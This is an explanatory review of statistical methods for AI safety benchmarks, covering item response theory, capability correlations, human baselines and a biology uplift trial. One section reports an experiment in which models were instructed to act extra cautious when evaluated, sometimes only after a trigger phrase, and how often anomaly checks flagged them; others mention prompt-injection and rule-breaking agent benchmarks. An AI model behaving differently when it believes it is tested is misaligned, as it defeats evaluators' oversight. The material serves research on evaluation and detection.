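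Ho and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of using totals. If someone split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the method would give it twice the weight, even though no model had answered any new questions. The current list already includes four versions or parts of FrontierMath. *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data* (2026) argues that researchers need results for individual items to diagnose what is wrong with an evaluation. Such data would also allow an index to weight questions instead of benchmarks.

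Developers can influence the scores too. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that developers can train models for particular benchmarks, which makes the models appear more capable than they are. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself, partly to reduce the bias that arises when developers publish only their best results.

One number per model predicts most results fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explained 81% of the variation on average. But the prediction errors follow a pattern. Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a picture was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. This is differential item functioning again, but across whole benchmarks instead of items. For a reader interested in one skill, such as hacking, tests of that skill are useful alongside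 the index.

### Models at the top of a saturated test

Ho and colleagues devised their method partly because benchmarks saturate, meaning that most models score near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them. Safety benchmarks also saturate. In the data Stewart and colleagues used, three of HELM Safety's sets of harmful requests had average pass rates between 92% and 94%.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) report that the two-parameter model can still distinguish between the highest-scoring AI models. They fitted it to six safety benchmarks, including Anthropic Red Team, which contains 1,000 attempts by people to draw out harmful answers. On that benchmark, 67 of 77 AI models responded safely more than 95% of the time, but the abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues note that raw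 scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can correspond to abilities nearly five units apart.

These two models differ in a way that matters, since one gave 43 unsafe answers in 1,000 and the other gave one. But the raw scores already show that difference when failures are counted instead of passes. On all six benchmarks, the rank correlation between ability and raw score was at least 0.97 (1 would mean identical order). The new scale mostly widens the gaps between the highest-scoring models.

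The models at the very top are much harder to tell apart. A model with no unsafe answers has no finite best-fitting ability, because a higher ability always makes a perfect record more likely. Statisticians get a finite estimate by adding a prior, an assumption made before seeing the results about how abilities are distributed. Spagliardi and colleagues assume a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how much the prior matters in a simplified test of 1,000 items, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

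| Unsafe answers in 1,000 | Ability from the answers alone | With a prior of standard deviation 1 | With a prior of standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 3.10 | 3.03 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 6.21 | 4.96 | 5.68 |
| 1 | 6.91 | 5.09 | 5.99 |
| 0 | Infinite | 5.25 | 6.43 |

The choice of prior makes almost no difference to the estimate for the model with 43 failures, but doubling the prior's standard deviation raises the estimate for the model with no failures by more than one unit.

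The bell curve also fits the Anthropic Red Team results badly. It would put 12% of models above 1.19 and fewer than one in a billion above 6.06, but 87% of the actual models are above 1.19. The "five units" are therefore standard deviations of an assumed population that doesn't resemble the 77 real models.

Ability estimates need error margins for the same reason. Balkır and colleagues estimate the probability that one model is better than another as

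Φ((θ₁ − θ₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and each SE is the standard error of an ability. In the simplified test, without a prior, the model with one unsafe answer has about a 71% chance of being better than the model with two, and a chance above 99.9% of being better than the model with 43. Balkır and colleagues suggest calling two models tied if the probability never reaches a chosen level of confidence. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticizes earlier benchmark research for reporting abilities without such margins.

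The judge's errors add uncertainty that these margins leave out. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail about ten times in 1,000, which is more than enough to change the order of the top models. Ranking those models better requires harder items and a more accurate judge.

### Reaching the same ranking with fewer items

Item response theory is more useful for reducing the cost of a test. An item reveals most about a model when the result is uncertain and the slope is steep. For the two-parameter model, its information is

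I = a² · P(pass) · (1 − P(pass))

An item with a slope of 1 provides 0.25 units of information if the model passes it half the time, and about 0.01 if the model passes it 99% of the time. Adaptive tests update the ability estimate after each answer and then choose the most informative remaining item.

Spagliardi and colleagues tested adaptive selection of requests on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 requests in 314 risk categories. They used some models to estimate the item parameters and then ranked ten others. With six adaptively chosen requests per model, the ranking correlated at 0.91 with the ranking from the whole benchmark, compared with 0.73 for six random requests. With 38 requests, the two methods were nearly equal (0.94 for adaptive selection and 0.93 for random). On HarmBench, random selection did as well as the adaptive method.

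The savings apply only to the overall ranking. Six requests can't cover 314 categories, so a developer who ran only those would learn almost nothing about most of the risks the benchmark covers.

### These items or items of this kind

A result on a fixed benchmark can show how well a model does on the benchmark's own items, and it can also be used to estimate how well the model would do on similar items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

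Suppose two models each score 80% on 100 items, with ten attempts at each item. Model C always passes the same 80 items and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is almost certainly very close to 80%, but another 100 items might include more or fewer of the kind it fails, so its generalized accuracy is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. Model D passes every item in eight of ten attempts. Because the items are all equally hard for D, its benchmark and generalized accuracy are each uncertain by about 2.5 points either way.

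Testers often calculate a margin of error by dividing the standard deviation of the item results by the square root of the number of items. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this margin is valid for generalized accuracy (expected performance on similar questions) but too wide for benchmark accuracy (performance on the benchmark itself). Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

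The NIST researchers propose estimating generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression. The simplest version resembles the one-parameter formula, except that it treats item difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. The researchers tested 22 models on three benchmarks of science, reasoning and general knowledge. The regression produced estimates similar to simple averages, with narrower margins of error, but it requires more assumptions.

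Item response theory also helps to check the items. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. For a safety benchmark, such a mismatch could mean that models find it hard to refuse a request the designers thought easy to refuse, or that the judge is scoring the responses wrongly.

None of the three benchmarks tests safety, but the same distinction applies to benchmarks that do. If one team wrote all the harmful requests in a benchmark, generalized accuracy might describe performance on little more than other requests that team would have written.

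### Few models and many items

AI benchmarks usually test a few dozen models on hundreds or thousands of items, whereas a large exam can test many thousands of students on perhaps 50. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated tests with few models and many items to see how well the method works. They took item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks and generated results under three common versions of the theory. Because they had set the true values themselves, they could check how closely four estimation tools recovered them.

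The study tested four tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical tools could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster ones could handle the size, but gave unreliable rankings and item parameters when there were few models or when abilities didn't follow a bell curve. Stewart and colleagues used one of the four tools, a fast approximate method called variational inference, as did Spagliardi and colleagues.

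The table gives a rough calculation of the smallest possible standard error of an item's difficulty under the one-parameter model, assuming that the AI models' abilities are known exactly.

| Number of models | Item that half the models pass | Item that 95% of the models pass |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.58 | 1.32 |
| 29 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 81 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

With 29 models, the estimated difficulty of an item that nearly all of them pass has a 95% margin of error of at least 1.7 units either way. When every model passes an item, its estimated difficulty has no lower limit. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) warns that items that are too easy or too hard cause this problem and that small groups of models make it more likely.

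Spagliardi and colleagues may have had too few models to estimate item parameters well. Their largest benchmark, SafetyBench, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions, but they had results from only 29 models and set ten aside for checking, which left 19 to estimate a difficulty and a slope for every question. Even with about 3,000 questions, the adaptive ranking had a correlation of only 0.82 with the ranking from the full benchmark, while the same number of random questions reached 0.97. They don't attribute this to the small number of models, but poor item estimates would produce such a result.

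Adding models helps less if they are near-copies of one another. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, of which only 869 were distinct, from 50 combinations of model family and size. According to the paper, this does not harm estimates of item difficulty. That would be true if related models failed independently after accounting for ability, but models with the same training data may well share specific weaknesses, in which case the effective sample size could be closer to 50 than to 1,000.

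Models' abilities also often don't follow a bell curve. In *Messier* (2026), which combines results from many agent benchmarks, the distribution has a long tail of weak models. A leaderboard might also have separate clusters of old and new models.

More encouragingly, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated item difficulties from 12 models, repeated the estimate with each model removed in turn, and found that the results remained stable. This shows that no single model determined the estimates, but it is weak evidence that they are accurate. Any two of the 11-model groups share ten models, and a different set of 12 might give different difficulties.

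### One parameter or two

Spagliardi and colleagues chose the two-parameter model because the items in safety benchmarks differ widely in how sharply they separate AI models. An item's slope measures this sharpness, and on their benchmarks the standard deviation of the slopes was between 46% and 97% of the average slope. The one-parameter model gives every item the same slope, so it can't be used to identify the few items that account for most of the separation between AI models.

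Balkır and colleagues chose the one-parameter model, which uses the same slope for all items. An item's difficulty b can then be calculated from its average score p across the AI models tested, as b = log((1 − p)/p). This model also has half as many item parameters to estimate as the two-parameter model, which has 22,870 for SafetyBench.

The extra parameters don't always improve a ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues gave models 78 random items from WMDP, a test of hazardous biological knowledge. Ability estimates from the two-parameter model correlated at 0.80 with the ranking on the full benchmark, while plain averages correlated at 0.86. The comparison favours plain averages somewhat, because the full ranking also used them.

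The one-parameter model is easier to defend for a public ranking in which every AI system took the same items, because it weights all items equally and ranks the systems in the order of their raw scores. The two-parameter model is better suited to choosing items for a shorter test, provided that enough different systems have taken the full one. If the two models rank a pair of systems in opposite orders, the testers should publish the items responsible so that readers can judge whether those items deserve the extra weight.

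## How far safety scores overlap with general capability and with each other

Item response theory can rank models, but it can't show whether the ranking reflects safety. If the models at the top of a safety scale are just the most capable, a mathematics test might have ranked them equally well. Researchers check for this by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models.

### One number for general capability

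*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. A developer who trains a larger model may see its score on a "safety" benchmark rise without having worked on safety. The researchers wanted to find out which benchmarks make this possible.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including school mathematics, medical exam questions and commonsense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 1. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models:

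capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark and each w is that benchmark's weight. The scores ranged from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

This single sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in all 12 sets of results. That is about what one would expect given the benchmarks' average correlation with each other, which was 0.675. If every pair had exactly that correlation, the share would be (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%.

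The researchers then calculated Spearman's correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some benchmarks' scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model. This correlation compares only the order of the models and is −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The researchers call anything below 0.4 low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82.

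| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding popular falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
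| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. WMDP had a strong negative correlation, which is almost inevitable because more capable models know more about most subjects, including dangerous ones.

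A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how closely its scores track general capability. BBQ, a bias test, has some questions where the text doesn't say which person did something and others where it does. Scores on the first kind had a correlation of −0.37 with capability, compared with 0.77 for the second. The second kind mainly tests reading, yet Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported those scores as a safety result.

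The scoring rule can also affect how closely a safety score tracks general capability. When models answered TruthfulQA in their own words, the share of truthful answers had a correlation of 0.33 with capability. The correlation rose to 0.73 when answers also had to be informative, which ruled out replies such as "I have no comment."

The clearest example is measuring whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. (Machine-learning researchers also call this calibration, but it is unrelated to calibrating a benchmark's scale.) One popular measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that claims 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfectly accurate confidence but a Brier score of 0.24. A model that claims 95% and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but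 it gets a better score of 0.0925 because it makes fewer mistakes. For chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates the confidence error.

The weaker correlations in the table are uncertain. With 26 models, the measured correlation of −0.31 between jailbreak resistance and capability has a 95% range of roughly −0.63 to 0.09, so the two may be unrelated. That range is probably too narrow, because eight of the 26 models are versions of Qwen 1.5.

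### What a high correlation shows

adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, summarised the study on the forum LessWrong, where two readers questioned the method. One, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation ignores the size of an improvement. If scores rise from 90.1% to 90.9% in exact order of capability, Spearman's correlation is 1, but no developer could advertise a gain of less than a point as a breakthrough. Adamk, one of the study's authors, largely agreed. He explained that they had used correlations to have one standard measure for all benchmarks, and that a benchmark whose scores barely vary would usually be less open to safetywashing.

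The other reader, shash42, argued that the correlations may reflect the history of AI more than the benchmarks themselves. More capable models tend to be newer, and their developers may have done more safety training. Choosing different models could therefore change the result, and someone could deliberately pick models that make a benchmark look independent of capability. Adamk accepted that the correlations don't show cause and may not hold for future models, but defended them as a practical first step towards learning which safety problems will remain as models grow. He thought they made most sense among models trained with similar techniques.

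If more capable models really do repeat fewer falsehoods, even a perfect test of falsehoods would correlate with capability. Ren and colleagues accept that some safety properties improve with capability, and conclude that researchers should concentrate on the ones that don't. That is reasonable advice, but they also write that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". The correlation alone can't show whether a benchmark tests the wrong thing or tests a safety property that improves with capability.

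Whether a better score comes from safety work or from general capability matters less to a buyer, who benefits from a model that repeats fewer falsehoods either way. It matters more when a developer claims credit for safety work. One remedy is to compare a model's scores before and after applying a safety technique. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have often ignored such norms once a benchmark became popular, and they prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

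Their data come from models that are now more than two years old, and later studies have mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents choose dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) supports shash42's point about the choice of models. The correlation between capability and results on misalignment tests was −0.45 for the first 21 models, 0.07 for 19 added later and −0.16 for all 40. But the margin of error for all 40 includes −0.44, so the underlying relationship may not have changed.

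Pooling results across models and languages can produce a misleading correlation. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten models in ten languages and found a correlation of −0.47 between accuracy on general-knowledge questions and the attack success rate. After subtracting the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. Models that scored higher on the knowledge questions in a particular language than those averages would predict therefore tended not to be harder to attack in that language.

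### Eight benchmarks, perhaps three abilities

A comparison of 56 benchmarks by Desai and colleagues suggests that safety benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. Benchmarks for the same capability mostly ranked models alike, but correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks and among benchmarks for recognising unsafe content were often near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, since each of these concepts may have several parts.

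*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, from August 2026, examines the overlap in more detail, using 192 chat models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. Each model answered each item once, with output randomness set to zero, and each benchmark's own judge scored the answers. The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter item response model to each benchmark, which gave each AI model up to eight ability estimates. Of the 192 models, 134 had a valid score on every item the researchers kept.

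They then used factor analysis on those 134 models to look for a small number of unobserved quantities, or factors, that could explain why some of the eight abilities rise and fall together. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers chose three and named each after the benchmarks most closely related to it.

| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
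| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (all lists of harmful requests), with OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful) at the opposite end |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer (another list of harmful requests) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests) and Health-ORSC (health requests) |

Refusal strictness had almost no correlation with truthfulness (0.01) but a correlation of 0.65 with contextual harm.

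There is strong evidence for more than one factor but weaker evidence for exactly three. In a check on the individual items, using models left out of the fitting, a second factor brought a large improvement and a third brought less than half as much. Two factors were best by one statistical criterion. The researchers say they can't settle the choice between two and three.

They also caution that nobody has validated the factors' names. The factor called truthfulness oddly combines TruthfulQA with a list of harmful requests. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which define the contextual harm factor, are also the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by looking for set phrases in the answer, so some of their agreement could come from the scoring method rather than from how the models behave. Because the study included no capability benchmarks, it can't show how much of any factor is general capability.

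### How an average can reward refusing everything

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests, were between −0.67 and −0.77, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. A model could still do well on both kinds of benchmark, because correlations of that size leave between 41% and 55% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other.

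An average across benchmarks can hide this trade-off, for example when five benchmarks use harmful requests and only one uses harmless requests. That is the ratio in the study if Health-ORSC and TruthfulQA are set aside.

| | Model that refuses everything | Model that discriminates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, on each of five benchmarks | 100% | 80% |
| Harmless requests answered, on one benchmark | 0% | 90% |
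| Average of the six benchmarks | 83% | 82% |
| Average with equal weight for the two kinds of request | 50% | 85% |

A model that is useless to everybody gets the highest plain average. It comes first whenever harmful requests get more than about 82% of the weight, and they get 83% here because five of the six benchmarks test them. That weight comes from how many similar benchmarks happened to be in the collection, not from a deliberate choice. Adding a sixth list of harmful requests would increase the useless model's lead.

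A combined safety score can be easier to estimate without being a better measure of safety. The researchers found that a combined score is easier to estimate from a few items when its component scores rise and fall together. When they reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the ranking from 25 adaptively chosen items correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from all the items, up from 0.79. But the reversed score rewards refusing harmless requests, so the average measures strictness more consistently, and a model that refused everything would rank first.

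Safety scores can also reflect a company's filter instead of its model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got perfect safety scores because the companies' filters blocked the prompts before they reached the models. Those scores provide no evidence about how the models would respond to the prompts, or about whether the filters also block harmless ones.

Anyone who combines safety scores has to decide how much a harmful answer matters compared with a needless refusal. A school and a poison-control centre could reasonably decide differently. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* therefore recommends reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any total. The recommendation counts against a general "safety score" meant to serve everyone, but it doesn't rule out a single number for one well-defined purpose.

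### Shorter tests and suspicious answers

If several benchmarks overlap, testers can save money by running fewer items. The study built a fixed 25-item test for each of three factors. For models not used to choose the items, the short tests' rankings correlated with the full set's rankings at 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Randomly chosen items did almost as well for refusal strictness (0.90) and contextual harm (0.87), but much worse for truthfulness (0.67).

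Adaptive tests needed even fewer items. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten items, 97–99% fewer than in the full benchmarks, estimated scores with 18–34% less error than ten random items. The rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks. With 50 items, however, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. A short test also has the same weaknesses as the full benchmark, and the researchers warn that its items may be less informative about future models.

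The same item estimates can reveal suspicious answer patterns. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones has an unlikely record, even if its total score is ordinary. To test this, the researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Some models received this instruction for every item, some only for their weakest category of harm, and some only when a trigger phrase appeared. They set the detection threshold so that it would also flag 10% of normal models.

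| When the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every item | 11 of 31 (35%) |

Uniform caution is harder to spot because it looks like the normal behaviour of a stricter model. Comparing the model's results with its earlier ones caught 84% of those cases, but an auditor needs access to the earlier results.

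A flag only justifies checking a model again, because most flags can be false alarms. If ten models in 1,000 were cautious only in their weakest category, the alarm would catch about nine of them but would also flag 99 of the 990 normal models. The real detection rate could also be lower, because the suspicious models tested were all following a written instruction, and none had been trained to evade detection.

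Comparing new answers with earlier ones can also show that a service has changed while keeping the same name. After two months, one online model's answers were scored differently on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation. An old score may therefore belong to a different system from the one now offered under that name.

### What four rankings of agents can establish

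Benchmarks for agents might agree even less than those for chatbots, because they test such different behaviour. Li and colleagues audited 40 of these benchmarks and ran twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test whether instructions hidden in emails or other data can take over the agent, and ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks rules to meet a target. The table shows scores for five of the models, and higher scores mean less safe.

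| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

Grok 4.20 looks the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. To summarise the agreement among all four rankings, Li and colleagues calculated Kendall's W. This statistic adds up each model's four ranks and measures how far the totals spread out. If the benchmarks agree, some models get low ranks every time and others get high ones, so the totals differ widely. If the benchmarks don't agree, high and low ranks cancel out and the totals are similar. The formula is

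W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

where m is the number of benchmarks, n is the number of models, and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total and the average total. W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. Four random rankings give 0.25 on average, not 0.

Li and colleagues found W = 0.10 for the 11 models that had results on all four benchmarks. The p-value was 0.94, meaning that random rankings would agree at least this much 94% of the time. A W of 0.10 corresponds to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of rankings.

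Four benchmarks' rankings of 11 models are enough to detect only fairly strong agreement. W has to reach about 0.46 to be significant at the 5% level, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.28. If the true average correlation were 0.2, W would be expected to be about 0.40, and a study of this size would usually miss the agreement.

InjecAgent adds hardly any information because 10 of the 11 models tied at zero, and how those ties are treated affects W. If tied models share a rank and the standard correction for ties is applied, the published scores give a W of about 0.19 instead of 0.10, with a p-value of about 0.67. This is still no evidence of agreement, but the average correlation is then close to zero.

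Hidden instructions succeeded every time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test the same risk. Li and colleagues think that these capable models follow all instructions, including hidden ones, and note that results were consistent across AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. But a scoring error that affected every workplace would also produce consistent results. They calculated the attack success rate by subtracting AgentDojo's "security" score from 1. If that score already counted successful attacks, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed, and correcting it would raise W to about 0.56, with a p-value of about 0.01. The published results don't show that this happened, but the size of the change in W shows how much the conclusion depends on one benchmark.

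Li and colleagues write that the results are "consistent with them measuring independent safety dimensions", which is true but weak, because the results are also consistent with modest agreement. A failure to find agreement does not show that the benchmarks disagree. The strongest sign of disagreement was a negative correlation between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench (−0.53 on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement), but it was not significant after correcting for the six pairs compared.

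Showing that two benchmarks rank models independently takes many more models. If two rankings of 11 models have a measured Spearman correlation of zero, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. With 134 models, as in the factor analysis of chatbots, the range would be about −0.17 to 0.17.

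## Human baselines and control groups

Tests with people are needed to show whether the best model is as good as a specialist, or whether an amateur would do better with its help, because comparing models with one another can't answer either question. To get a human baseline, researchers give people the same test as the model and compare the scores. In a study with a control group, some people have access to a model and others work without it. Safety researchers call the difference between the two groups' results uplift.

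A model can do well on the first comparison and badly on the second, because it may answer written questions better than virologists do but give a beginner little help with lab work. Only about a third of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed made even the first, simpler comparison of models with people.

### Which people

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a human baseline for Google DeepMind's efforts to track how close AI is to the full range of human mental abilities. The baseline would be a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. An AI system's result would be the percentage of that sample it outperforms.

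A sample of the general adult population suits a question about people in general. In a test of dangerous biological knowledge, however, outperforming most adults would show little, because most adults know almost no virology. It is more useful to compare a model with the experts whose help an attacker would otherwise need, and with the novices who might turn to a model instead.

The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to fix practical problems in virology experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with internet access got 5.1% of its questions right and experts got 22.2%. A model that scored 20% would be about four times as accurate as the novices and slightly less accurate than the experts.

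The experts' score looks low partly because of how answers are marked. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. On a question with six statements, an expert with an independent 78% chance of judging each one correctly would get the whole question right only 22.5% of the time (0.78⁶).

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a very different human average, 40%, for 350 virology questions from SecureBio, which also supplied several researchers for the novice study. Its account of the test doesn't describe the people who averaged 40%. A reader told only that a model scored 30% on "expert virology questions" couldn't tell whether it did better or worse than an expert.

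The answer can also depend on how researchers summarise the same experts' results. OpenAI gave 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience a set of questions about faulty laboratory protocols. The median scientist scored 42%, but their consensus scored 54%. A model with 48% would beat the typical scientist and lose to the group. (All the models in the card scored below both figures.)

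### Which questions

Experts often answer only the questions in their own field, which can raise the human baseline. Suppose a test has 50 questions on influenza and 50 on herpes viruses, and virologists get 30% right on the virus they specialise in and 10% on the other. The expert baseline is 30% if they answer only the questions in their speciality, and 20% if they answer all of them. A model that scores 25% is below expert level by the first baseline and above it by the second.

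One solution is to compare the model with each expert on that expert's own questions. According to Zhang and colleagues, a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions within the experts' own specialities.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new language model, makes a looser comparison. The model took only the text portion of the same test, which leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images, and the human reference figures come from experts who each answered their own subset of questions. A lead of 30 percentage points over the experts would probably remain if these differences were removed, but a lead of three points might not.

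### Tools, time and pay

Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. A reader can check this only if the developer has published the model's settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results on 635 benchmarks and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result.

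Identical conditions can still be unfair to people. A test built for models may be awkward for a human to use, and a person may need hours for what a model does in seconds. People get tired or bored, and may not try hard unless the result affects their pay. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. Most of the novices who answered the written questions were staff on an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, as the researchers point out, but also little reason to persist with a hard question.

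A weak human baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Testers who work hard to bring out a model's full capability therefore need to put similar effort into helping the people they compare it with do their best.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what developers should report about chemical and biological benchmarks. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. For human baselines, they rely heavily on recommendations by Kevin Wei and colleagues (2025), who warn that small samples have often made baselines unreliable and advise researchers to calculate in advance how many participants they need.

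The standard has two levels for each item.

| Item | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them, and any bias this may have caused |
| Results | A suitable summary, such as the average | A margin of error, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the people's test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, how long a typical question took, and any problems |
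| No human baseline | The reason, and another way to interpret the score | Details supporting the reason, and the strengths and uncertainties of the alternative |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the standard with an invented baseline from 15 experts, who average 62% with a 95% interval of 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 70% would be above the average but within the interval. Halving the width of the interval would take about 60 experts. In the same example, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivering them, so even this carefully described group has no single "expert level".

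STREAM grades how well a report describes a test, not how good the test is. A developer could earn full credit for a baseline from three unmotivated students if the report described them accurately. Readers would then know to disregard the baseline, but current reports often don't give them enough information to judge. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many were included inconsistently and a few were missing from every report.

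### A control group in the laboratory

A human baseline compares a person's performance with a model's, but the usual worry about biological weapons is that a model could help a person make one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether models help people with biology tasks, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

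In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols or other guidance, and they had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

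This result doesn't show that models are useless to novices. Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and about 75 people per group are enough to detect a difference that large. At the rates they observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, they would have needed roughly 350 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

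The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimate that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helps at all. But the interval includes both no effect and a lower success rate, and the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one.

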